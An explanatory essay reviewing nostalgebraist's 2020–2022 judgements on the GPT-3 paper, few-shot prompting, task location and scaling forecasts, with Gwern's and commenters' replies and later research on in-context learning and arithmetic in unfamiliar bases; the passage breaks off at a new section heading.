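# nostalgebraist's record on GPT-3 and scaling, from "a disappointing paper" to Chinchilla

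## What did nostalgebraist say about GPT-3 in 2020, and what did Gwern reply?

nostalgebraist is the pseudonym of a writer on Tumblr and on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and artificial intelligence. Between 2020 and 2022 they published three widely read judgements on large language models, the kind of system that now runs chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In May 2020 they called the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 disappointing. In 2021 they forecast what larger models would be like, and in 2022 they argued that the supply of training text had become the limit on further progress. The 2020 post drew objections from several readers, among them Gwern, an essayist who took GPT-3 as strong evidence that neural networks become more intelligent simply by becoming larger.

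nostalgebraist (2020) wrote as an admirer of GPT-2, the model before GPT-3. They used machine learning in practical work, had retrained GPT-2 on at least eleven collections of text, and ran a Tumblr bot on it. For each of the bot's posts GPT-2 drafted ten to twenty candidates, a second model scored them for how much readers were likely to engage, and a third kept the tone within bounds. The bot had already published more than 5,000 posts. In June 2020 the blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post* (2020), named Gwern and nostalgebraist as two people he broadly trusted on AI who disagreed strongly about what GPT-3 implied.

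### Language models and the GPT-3 paper

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model's size is the number of its parameters, the values that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and general stage, developers run large amounts of text through the network and adjust the parameters to lower the loss, which is the average error of the predictions. In 2020, developers usually adapted a pretrained model to a particular task by fine-tuning it, which means adjusting the parameters further using thousands of solved examples of that task.

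In few-shot prompting, the user puts several solved examples into the input and the model continues the text, with no change to its parameters. nostalgebraist illustrated this with capital cities. A bare prompt contains only a question about the capital of France. A few-shot prompt contains questions and answers about the capitals of France, Spain and Lithuania, followed by a question about the capital of Brazil. A model that has picked up the pattern continues with the name of a city. Zero-shot prompting gives no solved examples, and one-shot prompting gives one.

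Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested how far this method would go with a much larger model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, against 1.5 billion for the largest GPT-2. It used GPT-2's design, except that some of the network's comparisons between tokens were sparser. The OpenAI team trained eight versions, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. Without any fine-tuning, they ran them on dozens of tasks with no examples, one example, and as many as fitted into the input, typically 10 to 100.

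Much of the later argument was about SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of language understanding. GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task. BERT-Large, a Google model about 500 times smaller, scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on about 125,000 examples, and the best fine-tuned system of the time scored 89.0. One can read these results as a triumph, since GPT-3 had seen almost none of the training data its rivals needed, or as a huge model roughly matching a small, familiar one.

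### The argument of the post

nostalgebraist took the second view, and began with novelty. GPT-3, they wrote, was "just a bigger GPT-2". The GPT-2 paper had shown what larger networks could do when few people knew it. Since then other groups had published models of 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters, and any of these deserved the name GPT-3 as much as OpenAI's did. Daniel Kokotajlo, a commenter, answered that GPT-2's makers had in effect made a prediction and the new paper had confirmed it. This seems to me-too readers of the trend a small thing, but it was not small to everyone: one commenter admitted to having half expected some hidden obstacle, and went from 60% to 90% confidence that language models would keep scaling. nostalgebraist later withdrew the complaint about the name and conceded that the consensus they had assumed did not exist.

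nostalgebraist's second complaint was about the examples in the prompt. If a model learned from them, its score should rise as more were added. nostalgebraist found one graph of score against number of examples, for SuperGLUE, and saw a gain from the first example followed by "a pretty flat line". Brown and colleagues described the same graph as a steady improvement, and reported that GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to overtake BERT-Large. Some of their results on other tasks, in per cent correct, support nostalgebraist's reading, and others support theirs.

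| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (school science questions) | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |

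So "flat after the first example" holds for some tasks but fails for others. Even when the score rises, the model isn't necessarily learning a new skill. On LAMBADA, the examples show it that the answer must be exactly one word, which is information about the format. Removing inserted symbols is better evidence of learning, because the task is artificial and GPT-3 could rarely do it without examples. nostalgebraist had missed the graph for that task on a first reading. In the second part of the post they called it more impressive, but thought the authors cared about it mainly as a way to get higher benchmark scores.

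nostalgebraist's third complaint was about benchmarks. They had valued GPT-2 because it wrote as if it had a broad grasp of language, and had treated its test scores as a party trick, like an artist painting with the wrong hand. The GPT-3 paper made the scores its main focus. nostalgebraist invoked Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value once people aim at it. They added that GPT-3 did not even score especially well, given how far it trailed the best system on SuperGLUE.

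nostalgebraist found one experiment far more interesting than the rest, though the paper gave it little room. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words and asked it to use each word in a sentence. To "farduddle", for instance, means to jump up and down very fast, and GPT-3 wrote a sentence about a little sister doing "crazy farduddles" during a game of tag. Developmental linguists give children tests of this kind, and earlier language models had struggled with them. nostalgebraist could not see why the team had stopped at six successful trials instead of running a larger sample and comparing model sizes, as it had for some forty duller tasks. GPT-3 in fact wrote only five of the six answers, because Brown and colleagues had written the first as a pattern for it to follow.

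The last complaint, about arithmetic, contains the most careful reasoning in the post. The authors had put 50 solved problems into the prompt before asking for another sum. nostalgebraist distinguished two things that the model might be doing:

- It might have learned ordinary arithmetic from its training text. The examples then have nothing to teach it, and can only signal that arithmetic is what the user wants.
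- It might have a general ability to work out unfamiliar formal systems from examples. The examples would then matter a great deal, but this would be an astonishing thing to find in a language model, and the authors made no such claim.

nostalgebraist guessed that the authors had the first possibility in mind, with the examples serving to "locate the task". This idea, task location, holds that a prompt tells the model which known task to perform and does not teach it a new one. But nobody who can add needs 50 sums to recognise addition. What could the fiftieth example rule out that the forty-ninth had not?

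The paper's numbers do not fit either account neatly. On four-digit addition, GPT-3 got 4.0% right with no examples, 14.0% with one and 25.5% with many. The extra examples helped, even though one is enough to show what a plus sign means. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, since Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found 17 of them. They left open whether the model learns tasks from a prompt or recognises them, and suggested that the answer varies by task. In the comments, nostalgebraist proposed testing this by giving the model made-up arithmetics in which the symbols have new meanings. If GPT-3 was using general reasoning to add, it should do roughly as well on these as on ordinary arithmetic.

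Later that summer, in a remark quoted in their 2021 essay *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist explained that they had called the paper disappointing, "which is not the same thing as calling the model disappointing". They compared OpenAI to people who discover a superintelligent alien and report only that it scores about 100 on an IQ test when blind drunk and in the middle of eight games of chess. This explanation fits the post's complaints about invented words and benchmarks. It fits less well with the post's description of GPT-3 itself as "so little of an advance", or with nostalgebraist's statement in the comments that GPT-3 was not the step forward that GPT-2 had been.

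### Gwern's reply

Gwern first replied in the comments, in a tone hostile enough that nostalgebraist broke off the exchange. Gwern argued that nostalgebraist had skimmed the paper, that half its graphs compared zero, one and many examples, and that a preference for other tasks was a matter of taste. Gwern thought the important results were the shape of the scaling curves and the learning from examples, and their implications for AI risk and OpenAI's research programme. The point about the graphs is only a partial answer, because comparing three settings shows that examples help but not what the tenth or fiftieth adds.

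The fuller case is in Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), and it starts from the loss. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss from its size, its data or its computing power. The one Gwern used for GPT-3 is

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where L is the loss and C the computing power spent on training, in petaflop/s-days (a day's work at a quadrillion operations per second). GPT-3 used 3,640 of these units, which gives a loss of about 1.73. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.048), or about 0.9, so every tenfold increase takes off roughly a tenth. If the curve bends, the same increase buys less. Gwern had expected a bend: the results of several models of up to 17 billion parameters had suggested that by 100 billion further growth might be hard to justify. Instead Brown and colleagues found that the trend continued for two more orders of magnitude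 of computing power with only a slight departure.

nostalgebraist did not dispute this. They called the fall in loss remarkably smooth, and doubted only that it brought anything new with it. Gwern's answer was that it already had. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict the next token and had built in no mechanism for learning from a prompt, yet the ability was there, and much stronger than in GPT-2.

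*The Scaling Hypothesis* offers an explanation. A network can lower its loss on a small body of text by memorising. Text on the scale of the internet contains more sums than any network can store, so at some point a rule for addition takes up less room than a table of answers. Likewise, the text contains countless slightly different tasks, and a general procedure for picking up a task from its context eventually takes up less room than a separate procedure for each. Gwern drew this suggestion from the research literature and had no experiment on GPT-3 to support it. Gwern also called the learning from examples "unpredicted", which overstates the surprise, because Brown and colleagues had thought it plausible that the ability would grow with scale and had trained GPT-3 to test that.

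The two writers disagreed less about benchmarks than their quarrel suggests. Gwern also thought the standard scores largely missed what was new about GPT-3, and blamed some of the low ones on poor prompts and the way the model splits words into tokens. Gwern wrote that nobody looking at the results on LAMBADA or Winogrande would have expected the jokes and stories GPT-3 could produce. Gwern had better evidence on this point, because nostalgebraist wrote in the days after the paper appeared, before OpenAI let outsiders use the model, while Gwern's essay draws on extensive samples of its writing. But samples collected by one enthusiast are a weak measurement, and Gwern called for new tests that would capture this kind of flexibility.

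The essay responds to a general attitude among AI researchers rather than to any one post, but it mocks an excuse close to what nostalgebraist had written in the comments, that fine-tuning does as much and the result was predictable and boring. Gwern referred to nostalgebraist's post directly two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), giving its title as the consensus when the paper was released and recalling how quickly opinion had changed. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS named the paper by Brown and colleagues an Outstanding Paper before the end of 2020. The post only partly fits the consensus Gwern described, in which people scoffed at the waste of training so large a model for moderate gains. nostalgebraist did find the gains moderate, but they objected to how OpenAI had tested the model, not to its decision to train one.

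### The exchange with dxu

A commenter named dxu pressed nostalgebraist on the paper's graphs. nostalgebraist had gone through the appendix, which plots each task's score against model size, and found that on many tasks the few-shot score was levelling off well below that of fine-tuned systems. On others it varied too much to show a trend. nostalgebraist granted that a few tasks, such as translation and Winogrande, looked more promising.

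dxu objected that a flat curve has two possible causes. The design may be unsuited to the task, in which case more parameters will not help. Or the task may need more parameters than the model has, and the score will shoot up once it has them, much as matter changes phase at a certain temperature. nostalgebraist had assumed the first without argument, dxu wrote, when the paper contained eight apparent cases of the second. Among them were arithmetic, word puzzles, the reading test SQuAD v2 and the third round of ANLI, a deliberately difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another.

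nostalgebraist replied that the point had at first seemed fair, but that on going back to the graphs they saw only noise, the bouncing around to be expected when each plotted point rests on too little data. For some of the eight this is plausible, and dxu conceded that several of the graphs were noisy. It cannot be right for arithmetic. Brown and colleagues used 2,000 problems for each type of sum, which keeps the sampling error to about one percentage point. The model with 13 billion parameters solved fewer than 10% of three-digit additions, and the full GPT-3 solved 80.2%. On ANLI, where the authors put the noise at 1.2 points, the smaller models hovered around chance and GPT-3 closed almost half the distance to the best system. nostalgebraist had listed ANLI among the flat curves. What the graphs could not show was whether these were sudden thresholds or steep slopes, since OpenAI had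 trained nothing between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

dxu's other objection was that nostalgebraist had made no concrete predictions. Asked what they would have expected of a model with 175 billion parameters, nostalgebraist answered that the loss would fall, that benchmark scores would rise as before, and that fine-tuned models would stay ahead. To dxu this merely extended existing trends, and someone who judges results only in hindsight never holds a view definite enough to be wrong. As a criticism of the post this is fair, because nothing in it names a result that would have impressed its author. In the comments nostalgebraist did commit themselves a little further, chiefly to the forecast that people would always prefer fine-tuning to few-shot prompting.

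dxu also saw a contradiction. How could nostalgebraist find it unsurprising that better language prediction brings better test scores, and still doubt that few-shot prompting would catch up with fine-tuning? nostalgebraist answered that the knowledge was already in the models, even the small ones, and that fine-tuning was simply a better way of getting it out. They compared themselves to a dog owner who reads a clumsy study of whether dogs feel empathy, criticises its methods, and then has to defend themselves against the charge of doubting that dogs feel anything.

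That confidence came from nostalgebraist's long use of GPT-2. Its four released sizes had all seemed to them to have the same "character", with the same strengths and persistent failures, and they were waiting for evidence that GPT-3 was different. But the largest GPT-2 was only about 13 times the size of the smallest, while GPT-3 was more than 100 times the size of the largest GPT-2.

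## Was nostalgebraist right about few-shot learning?

dxu was right that the post made no concrete predictions, but nostalgebraist made two in the comments, both about fine-tuning. Later research also bears on two of their ideas: task location, and the "fake arithmetic" test of general reasoning.

### Would people always prefer fine-tuning?

Nostalgebraist wrote of few-shot prompting as a tool for humans, "I expect fine-tuning will always be preferred." They based this on their own work, where spending a few days preparing labelled examples of the exact problem gave better results than anything they could produce without them. Few-shot prompting avoided that preparation, but finding a good prompt took time, the results were generally worse, and the model needed vastly more computing power.

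The forecast began to look wrong within weeks. In June 2020 OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers through an API, which let other programs send the model a prompt and receive its continuation. By early 2021, *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) described techniques for writing prompts that users of the API and of the text-adventure game AI Dungeon were sharing on blogs and social media. These users were rewording their prompts instead of collecting datasets.

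Neither of the two methods nostalgebraist compared became the usual one. Most people now type a request in plain language, with no solved examples, into a model that its developer has already fine-tuned. In instruction tuning, the developer fine-tunes a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that it will carry out new instructions too. Although this is a form of fine-tuning, the forecast was still wrong, because nostalgebraist was thinking of a practitioner who prepares a dataset for each problem, and most users never do that.

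Extra training still helps on some unusual tasks. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) describes a language model given extra pretraining to make predictions from tables of data. When the prompt held many examples, the model beat general models such as OpenAI's GPT-5-mini by about 15% on average.

### The gap on WiC, MultiRC and ANLI

nostalgebraist's other forecast was that few-shot prompting was unlikely to close the gap to fine-tuned systems on the tasks where its scores were levelling off. Their examples included WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, MultiRC, a test of reading comprehension, and ANLI.

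Brown and colleagues reported a few-shot score of 49.4% on WiC, which is chance on a yes-or-no question. A commenter replied that Matt Brockman, another GPT-3 user, had closed half the gap by changing the prompt, with no fine-tuning. A comment is thin evidence, and half the gap remained, but the result suggests that the prompt's wording caused much of the problem. Both sides of the argument with dxu had missed this possibility while debating whether GPT-3's design or its size was holding the score down. In their 2021 essay, nostalgebraist agreed that the paper's prompts for WiC were severely suboptimal.

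In November 2021, nostalgebraist added a correction to that essay that supports the same conclusion. It concerns P-tuning, a method that learns the prompt through training instead of having a person write it. With P-tuning, GPT-style models did about as well on SuperGLUE as BERT models of similar size. nostalgebraist had earlier estimated that a GPT-style model needed roughly 100 times as many parameters as a BERT-style one to compete. Much of that gap therefore seems to have come from handwritten prompts. But P-tuning learns from labelled data, so its success should be credited to training rather than few-shot prompting.

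Few-shot prompting did catch up in translation. *The unreasonable effectiveness of few-shot learning for machine translation* (2023) reports that a model trained only on unpaired text outperformed the best English–Chinese system from a 2021 competition when shown five example translations. *Dissecting In-Context Learning of Translations in GPTs* (2023) found that OpenAI's text-davinci-002, with eight examples, was highly competitive with the 2021 winner in German and Russian. These results don't refute nostalgebraist, who had named translation as one of the more promising curves.

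I think the forecast is doubtful for WiC and undecided for the other two tasks. It has also become hard to score, because developers often include benchmark-like tasks, with examples in the input, in instruction-tuning data. If a model trained this way does well on ANLI with a few examples, its performance may come from the prompt or from the fine-tuning.

### Do examples teach a task or locate it?

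nostalgebraist put the idea of task location most clearly in the 2021 essay. A hundred pairs of sentences cannot teach anyone French, so the examples must help by "informing an already competent translator that you are requesting a translation". They took this from a blog post by janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, which extended the experiments of Reynolds and McDonell.

Reynolds and McDonell had GPT-3 models translate French into English and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared three prompt formats: OpenAI's, a bare one that labels one line "French" and the next "English", and one that says a masterful translator is about to translate the phrase. These are the scores for the larger of their two models, which they believed to have 13 billion parameters.

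| Prompt | No examples | One example | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Bare language labels | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 32.9 | not tested | not tested |

With the bare labels, ten examples didn't improve the translations, and a single example made them worse. The model sometimes treated the example as the start of a story and carried its meaning over into the next translation. janus then looked at the failures from prompts without examples and found that the model had often produced a blank line or more French instead of attempting a translation. When it did attempt one, the quality was about as good as with examples.

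This is good evidence for task location, but it comes from a favourable case. It covers one language pair, and nobody could learn to translate from ten examples. On the smaller model, the prompt without examples scored slightly below OpenAI's format with ten examples. OpenAI had also reported 38.3 for the larger model with 64 examples, higher than any score in the table, and Reynolds and McDonell could not fit that many examples into the API.

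Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested the idea more broadly in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They put 16 solved examples into the prompt, then replaced the correct answers with random ones. A model that was learning the task from the examples should have done much worse, but accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points across 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. The team tested six language models, each with two ways of reading off its answer, but could afford to run GPT-3 on only six of the datasets.

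Other changes to the prompt reduced performance more. Replacing the example questions with unrelated sentences, for instance, usually lowered it by 3 to 16 points. So the examples mattered mainly because they showed what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to lay them out. Performance also improved little beyond eight examples, similar to the "pretty flat line" nostalgebraist had seen in the GPT-3 paper.

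The results change when the answers in the prompt are consistently wrong and the model is more capable. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in the examples, so that every positive film review was labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive". They marked the model's answers against the true labels. A model that uses the examples only to recognise the task should still score well, while one that learns the reversed rule should score far below 50%.

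text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it had mostly adopted the reversed rule. Google's PaLM models went as low as 31%. The original GPT-3 fell only to about the level of guessing, which means that the examples disrupted its usual answers without teaching it the new ones. Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", and large models lost little accuracy.

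They attribute the difference to size. The PaLM results support this, because those models differ only in size. The comparison between GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 is weaker evidence, because OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 differently and has not published its size. Instruction tuning made the PaLM models worse at following reversed labels but better at learning meaningless ones.

Someone who believes in task location can answer that "give the opposite of the usual answer" is a familiar task, and that the reversed examples only locate it. I find this hard to rule out when the model is choosing between two labels. It is less convincing when accuracy keeps rising over hundreds of examples because, as nostalgebraist argued about the fiftieth sum, a prompt that only identifies a task should stop helping once the task is clear.

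Later models can read much longer prompts, which makes this possible to check. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro improved on nine of ten image datasets by roughly the same amount each time the number of examples doubled. OpenAI's GPT-4o also improved on most of them, but less steadily. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) tested eleven openly available models on text. Classification kept improving with more examples, while the gains in summarization slowed. This makes sense if the models can already summarize but still have to learn the boundaries between a particular dataset's categories.

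The clearest case of learning is the table model in *MachineLearningLM*. With 8 to 512 examples in the prompt, its accuracy stayed within about 2% of that of a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees and learns a task entirely from the examples. The language model had no training on the particular task, though its makers had trained it to learn from examples of this kind.

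So nostalgebraist was largely right about GPT-3 on the language tasks that made up most of its paper. But task location is wrong as a general account of what examples do for a language model.

### The fake-arithmetic test

One proposal was to test GPT-3 on made-up systems of arithmetic. nostalgebraist wrote that a model adding by general reasoning should score about as well on these as on real arithmetic and do far better than guessing. nostalgebraist also expected such a model's scores to depend more on how complicated the made-up system was than on how closely it resembled ordinary arithmetic. Daniel Kokotajlo suggested inventing an operation, written "@", and showing the model a few results. dxu warned that many people would fail such a test too.

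Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, ran a gentler version, using addition in unfamiliar number bases. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and each place is worth nine times the one to its right. To add 27 and 35 in base 9:

1. Add the last digits: 7 + 5 is twelve, which is one nine and three left over. Write 3 and carry 1.
2. Add the first digits and the carry: 2 + 3 + 1 = 6.
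3. The answer is 63. In ordinary numbers this is 25 + 32 = 57, and 57 is six nines and three.

Someone who ignores the instruction and adds in base 10 gets 62. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 1,000 two-digit problems in each base and told it which base to use. These are the percentages it got right when they asked it to reason step by step.

| Base | No examples | 1 example | 4 examples | 16 examples |
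|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2 | 97.3 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 38.6 | 48.1 | 79.7 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 98.2 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 56.5 | 25.7 | 68.4 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 74.0 | 49.1 | 70.6 | 88.7 |

Without examples, GPT-4 met only one of nostalgebraist's three conditions. In other bases, it did far better than guessing but much worse than in base 10. Its scores followed how common the base is, not how complicated the addition is. Adding in base 8 is about as complicated as adding in base 9, but programmers use bases 8 and 16 a great deal. The model seemed to understand the instruction, since it could name the next number in base 9 nine times out of ten.

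GPT-3.5, a closer relative of GPT-3, got 99.0% right in base 10 and 9.8% in base 9. That fits the simpler of nostalgebraist's two explanations, that the model had only learned ordinary arithmetic.

The columns with examples fit nostalgebraist's argument that only a model working out an unfamiliar system should need them. Sixteen examples added less than two points in base 10 and almost fifty in base 9. The base 9 gain also counts against pure task location, because the prompt had already named the base. The examples included the working, which evidently helped GPT-4. Wu and colleagues noted that the gains were levelling off by sixteen examples, and doubted that more would remove the gap.

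*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) comes closer to what nostalgebraist had in mind, because the prompt never states the rule. The prompt shows sums such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, and the model has to continue 3 + 3 with 7. The study tested six language models and traced a mechanism inside them that handles such two-step problems, here ordinary addition followed by adding one. It found that the models reuse this mechanism in many other tasks. Some of the models' mistakes fitted neither ordinary addition nor the off-by-one rule.

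More recent models are better at arithmetic in unfamiliar bases, but they still make mistakes. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini solved every problem in a test that varied the base. In an example from *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 added 411 and 421200 in base 5 and got one digit wrong, despite a hint and several solved examples.

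Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, which gives them a way around the problem. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reprints a response to 66 + 50 in base 7. The model converts the numbers to 48 and 35 in base 10, adds them to get 83, and converts the result back to 146 in base 7. nostalgebraist had not considered this possibility. Translating the problem into familiar arithmetic is a good method, but it requires no new skill at adding.

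Smaller reasoning models still do better in base 10. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight openly available models sums and products of numbers with one to ten digits, with 32 attempts at each problem. Every base-10 addition had at least one correct answer. The models did worst on base-7 multiplication, where on average they left 40% of problems unsolved. Often they could solve a problem, but not reliably. For example, a model with 14 billion parameters solved 14% of six-digit base-7 multiplications on the first attempt and 84% within 32. None of the eight was among the strongest models of 2026, so the remaining gap may be a limitation of small models.

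The test was a good idea, and for models of GPT-3's generation the results were what nostalgebraist expected. They do not support the same conclusion about later models.

### What nostalgebraist thought in 2021

In a 2021 review of the post, nostalgebraist judged that it "holds up well in hindsight". They mainly stood by two criticisms. They still thought Brown and colleagues had caused a lot of confusion by calling few-shot prompting "meta-learning". They also objected that the paper focused on reproducing BERT's results when GPT-3 could probably have done things no earlier model could. If anything, they wrote, matching BERT with 175 billion parameters was an accidental argument against prompting.

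The complaint about meta-learning was reasonable given the evidence available in 2021, before the experiments with reversed labels and very long prompts were published. The argument against prompting has held up less well, because poor prompts were much of the reason for the low scores.

Nostalgebraist withdrew both the complaint about GPT-3's name and the remark that the GPT-3 paper was about the least interesting one imaginable in 2020 on transformers, the network design behind GPT-3. They now thought it valuable to learn what happens when someone enlarges a transformer that much, even if the answer is "nothing especially novel".

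They also admitted that they had misread OpenAI's intentions. They had assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompting in practice, and that the results were meant to illustrate what the model could do. The release of the API "blindsided" them. They had reacted the same way to the GPT-2 paper's tests without examples, and on rereading it they saw that OpenAI had been serious then too. Even after the API appeared, nostalgebraist wrote in another comment that they were "still bearish on the approach".

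## What did nostalgebraist expect of larger models, and what happened?

In November 2021 nostalgebraist published *larger language models may disappoint you*, a draft they had written in July and did not expect to finish. In a note at the top, they said they no longer fully endorsed all of its claims. They placed themselves between people who feared that a GPT-style model would soon outthink humanity and people who were indifferent to the subject. They wrote that future models would be "highly impactful, but banal".

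### The step nostalgebraist rejected

nostalgebraist reconstructed the case for scaling, as Gwern and others had made it, in four steps:

1. Developers can keep lowering the loss by adding computing power and data, without any new ideas, so somebody will.
2. The loss may go on falling until it reaches the entropy of text, the randomness that remains once a model has accounted for every pattern.
3. A model that had found every pattern would have a large share of all human abilities. To predict a textbook on advanced geometry perfectly, for instance, it would have to be able to write one.
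4. The falling loss makes models smarter fast enough to matter.

nostalgebraist accepted the first three steps and rejected the fourth. Making a model noticeably smarter might take ten times the computing power, or it might take a hundred such tenfold increases, which nobody could ever pay for. The abilities people care about might also all appear only when the loss is already very close to the entropy of text. The enthusiasts' evidence for step four was that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2, but nostalgebraist did not think anyone had shown this properly.

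They objected to using prompting to measure a model's abilities. To find out whether a mouse can solve a maze, an experimenter puts food at the end. Nothing comparable pushed GPT-3 toward correct answers, because OpenAI had trained it to continue a text as its author would have, mistakes included. Prompting therefore tends to underestimate what a model can do. It can also exaggerate the benefit of size, because a larger model is better at guessing which task the prompt sets, and people mistake this for improvement at the task itself.

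nostalgebraist wanted "ecological" tests, in which training rewards the model for using whatever ability it has. Fine-tuning does this, and it had let the much smaller BERT-Large match GPT-3 on most tasks. So either GPT-3 was far smarter than its scores suggested, or the extra size had bought very little, and "no one knows" which. Their November correction about P-tuning withdrew that remark, since the method already provided an ecological test for GPT-style models. They knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3, which left the question about scale open.

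### Gradual or sudden gains

nostalgebraist thought that larger models mostly became more reliable at things small models could already do a little. They argued this from the loss. For each token the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Raising p from 1% to 2% lowers the loss by log 2, exactly as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. Training therefore favours small improvements in a model's worst subjects over mastery of its best ones, and nostalgebraist concluded that abilities should grow gradually and across the board.

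nostalgebraist tested this on American presidents. OpenAI researchers had reported that models with 100 million parameters named George Washington for every president, while models with 3 billion had learned the order. nostalgebraist gave the GPT-2 models a list of presidents with their dates in office and looked at their lower-ranked guesses as well as the first. The smaller models often had the right name in their top ten.

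The only exception nostalgebraist knew of was GPT-3's arithmetic. In an addendum, they reported evidence against their view from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests contributed by many researchers. In a livestream in May 2021, its organisers had shown two tasks with smooth progress and two with a sudden jump at around 100 billion parameters. The average over all tasks also began to rise faster there. nostalgebraist still maintained in the comments that such a jump is "almost always an artifact of the map", and that anyone who looked closely enough would find a model of intermediate size that did 1% better than chance.

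janus offered a different explanation, that many tasks take several steps and one mistake ruins the result. Over a hundred steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds about three times in 100,000. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90% of the time. nostalgebraist had not thought of this. They agreed that it might explain arithmetic, and wondered whether one could produce a jump on any task by forcing the model to do it in steps.

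Researchers then had the same argument. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and collected many examples. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that all-or-nothing scoring produces many of these jumps in ability. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for sums that were nearly right, its sudden gain in arithmetic became gradual. They also created apparent jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing harsher scoring, which is close to what nostalgebraist had wondered about.

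This supports nostalgebraist's view of the mechanism but adds little to their case against step four. An accountant can't use a sum that has only most of its digits right, so what people can do with a model can change abruptly even when the underlying curve is smooth.

The claim that larger models improve at everything has held up less well. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes averages that follow smooth curves while individual tasks improve, level off or get worse with scale. Hu, Pan and colleagues trained a small network to forecast accuracy on 66 tasks from the early part of a training run. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve to the average loss. The models they studied had at most 12 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the largest ones. It does support one of nostalgebraist's doubts,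 because the average loss was a poor guide to any particular ability.

By late 2022 nostalgebraist had partly moved away from the view that models improve gradually. In a Tumblr post, *gpt-4 prediction*, they wrote that performance on some tasks improves smoothly, while on others it stays at zero and then "turns on" discontinuously, in an order nobody could predict.

### "Highly impactful, but banal"

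The first half of this forecast was right. ChatGPT had 100 million users by February 2023, three months after its release, according to *Scale, schlep, and systems*. nostalgebraist also expected larger models to fully automate all the routine language work that one could "almost imagine" automating with GPT-3. Current models can do most of that work, such as summarising, translating and drafting standard text. Whether the work is "fully" automated depends on how much checking the user still has to do, and nostalgebraist set no threshold.

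But nostalgebraist no longer expected the next model to be "highly impactful". In the weeks after ChatGPT appeared, they posted *gpt-4 prediction: it won't be very useful*. They declined to list tasks that GPT-4 would fail, calling this a form of gambling. They had considered naming Morse code, which no GPT model could yet handle, but decided that being right or wrong about it would mean nothing. Instead they predicted that for at least a year businesses would use GPT-4 for roughly the same kinds and amounts of work as GPT-3.

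Their reason was that nobody knew how to use these models. They compared OpenAI to a company that discovers nuclear fission and sells it through a panel of thousands of unlabelled knobs. They didn't think a chat interface would help. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to produce more of the kind of output that people rate highly. In nostalgebraist's view, this only taught the model to play an imaginary "super-intelligent Siri", with no fixed answer to what the product could do. They expected an ordinary office worker to try it, find that it didn't work, and use something else.

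nostalgebraist added a test: either this prediction or OpenAI's revenue projection would come true, but not both. Reuters (2022), in *ChatGPT owner OpenAI projects $1 billion in revenue by 2024*, had put the projection for 2023 at $200 million. By September 2024 the company expected about $3.7 billion for that year, as The New York Times (2024) reported in *OpenAI Is Growing Fast and Burning Through Piles of Money*. So the prediction failed by its author's own test. nostalgebraist had correctly guessed that GPT-4 would come as a chatbot, and had even called the format "great as a driver of adoption". They underestimated how much people would work out for themselves once they had adopted it.

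### Would Dumbledore stay dead?

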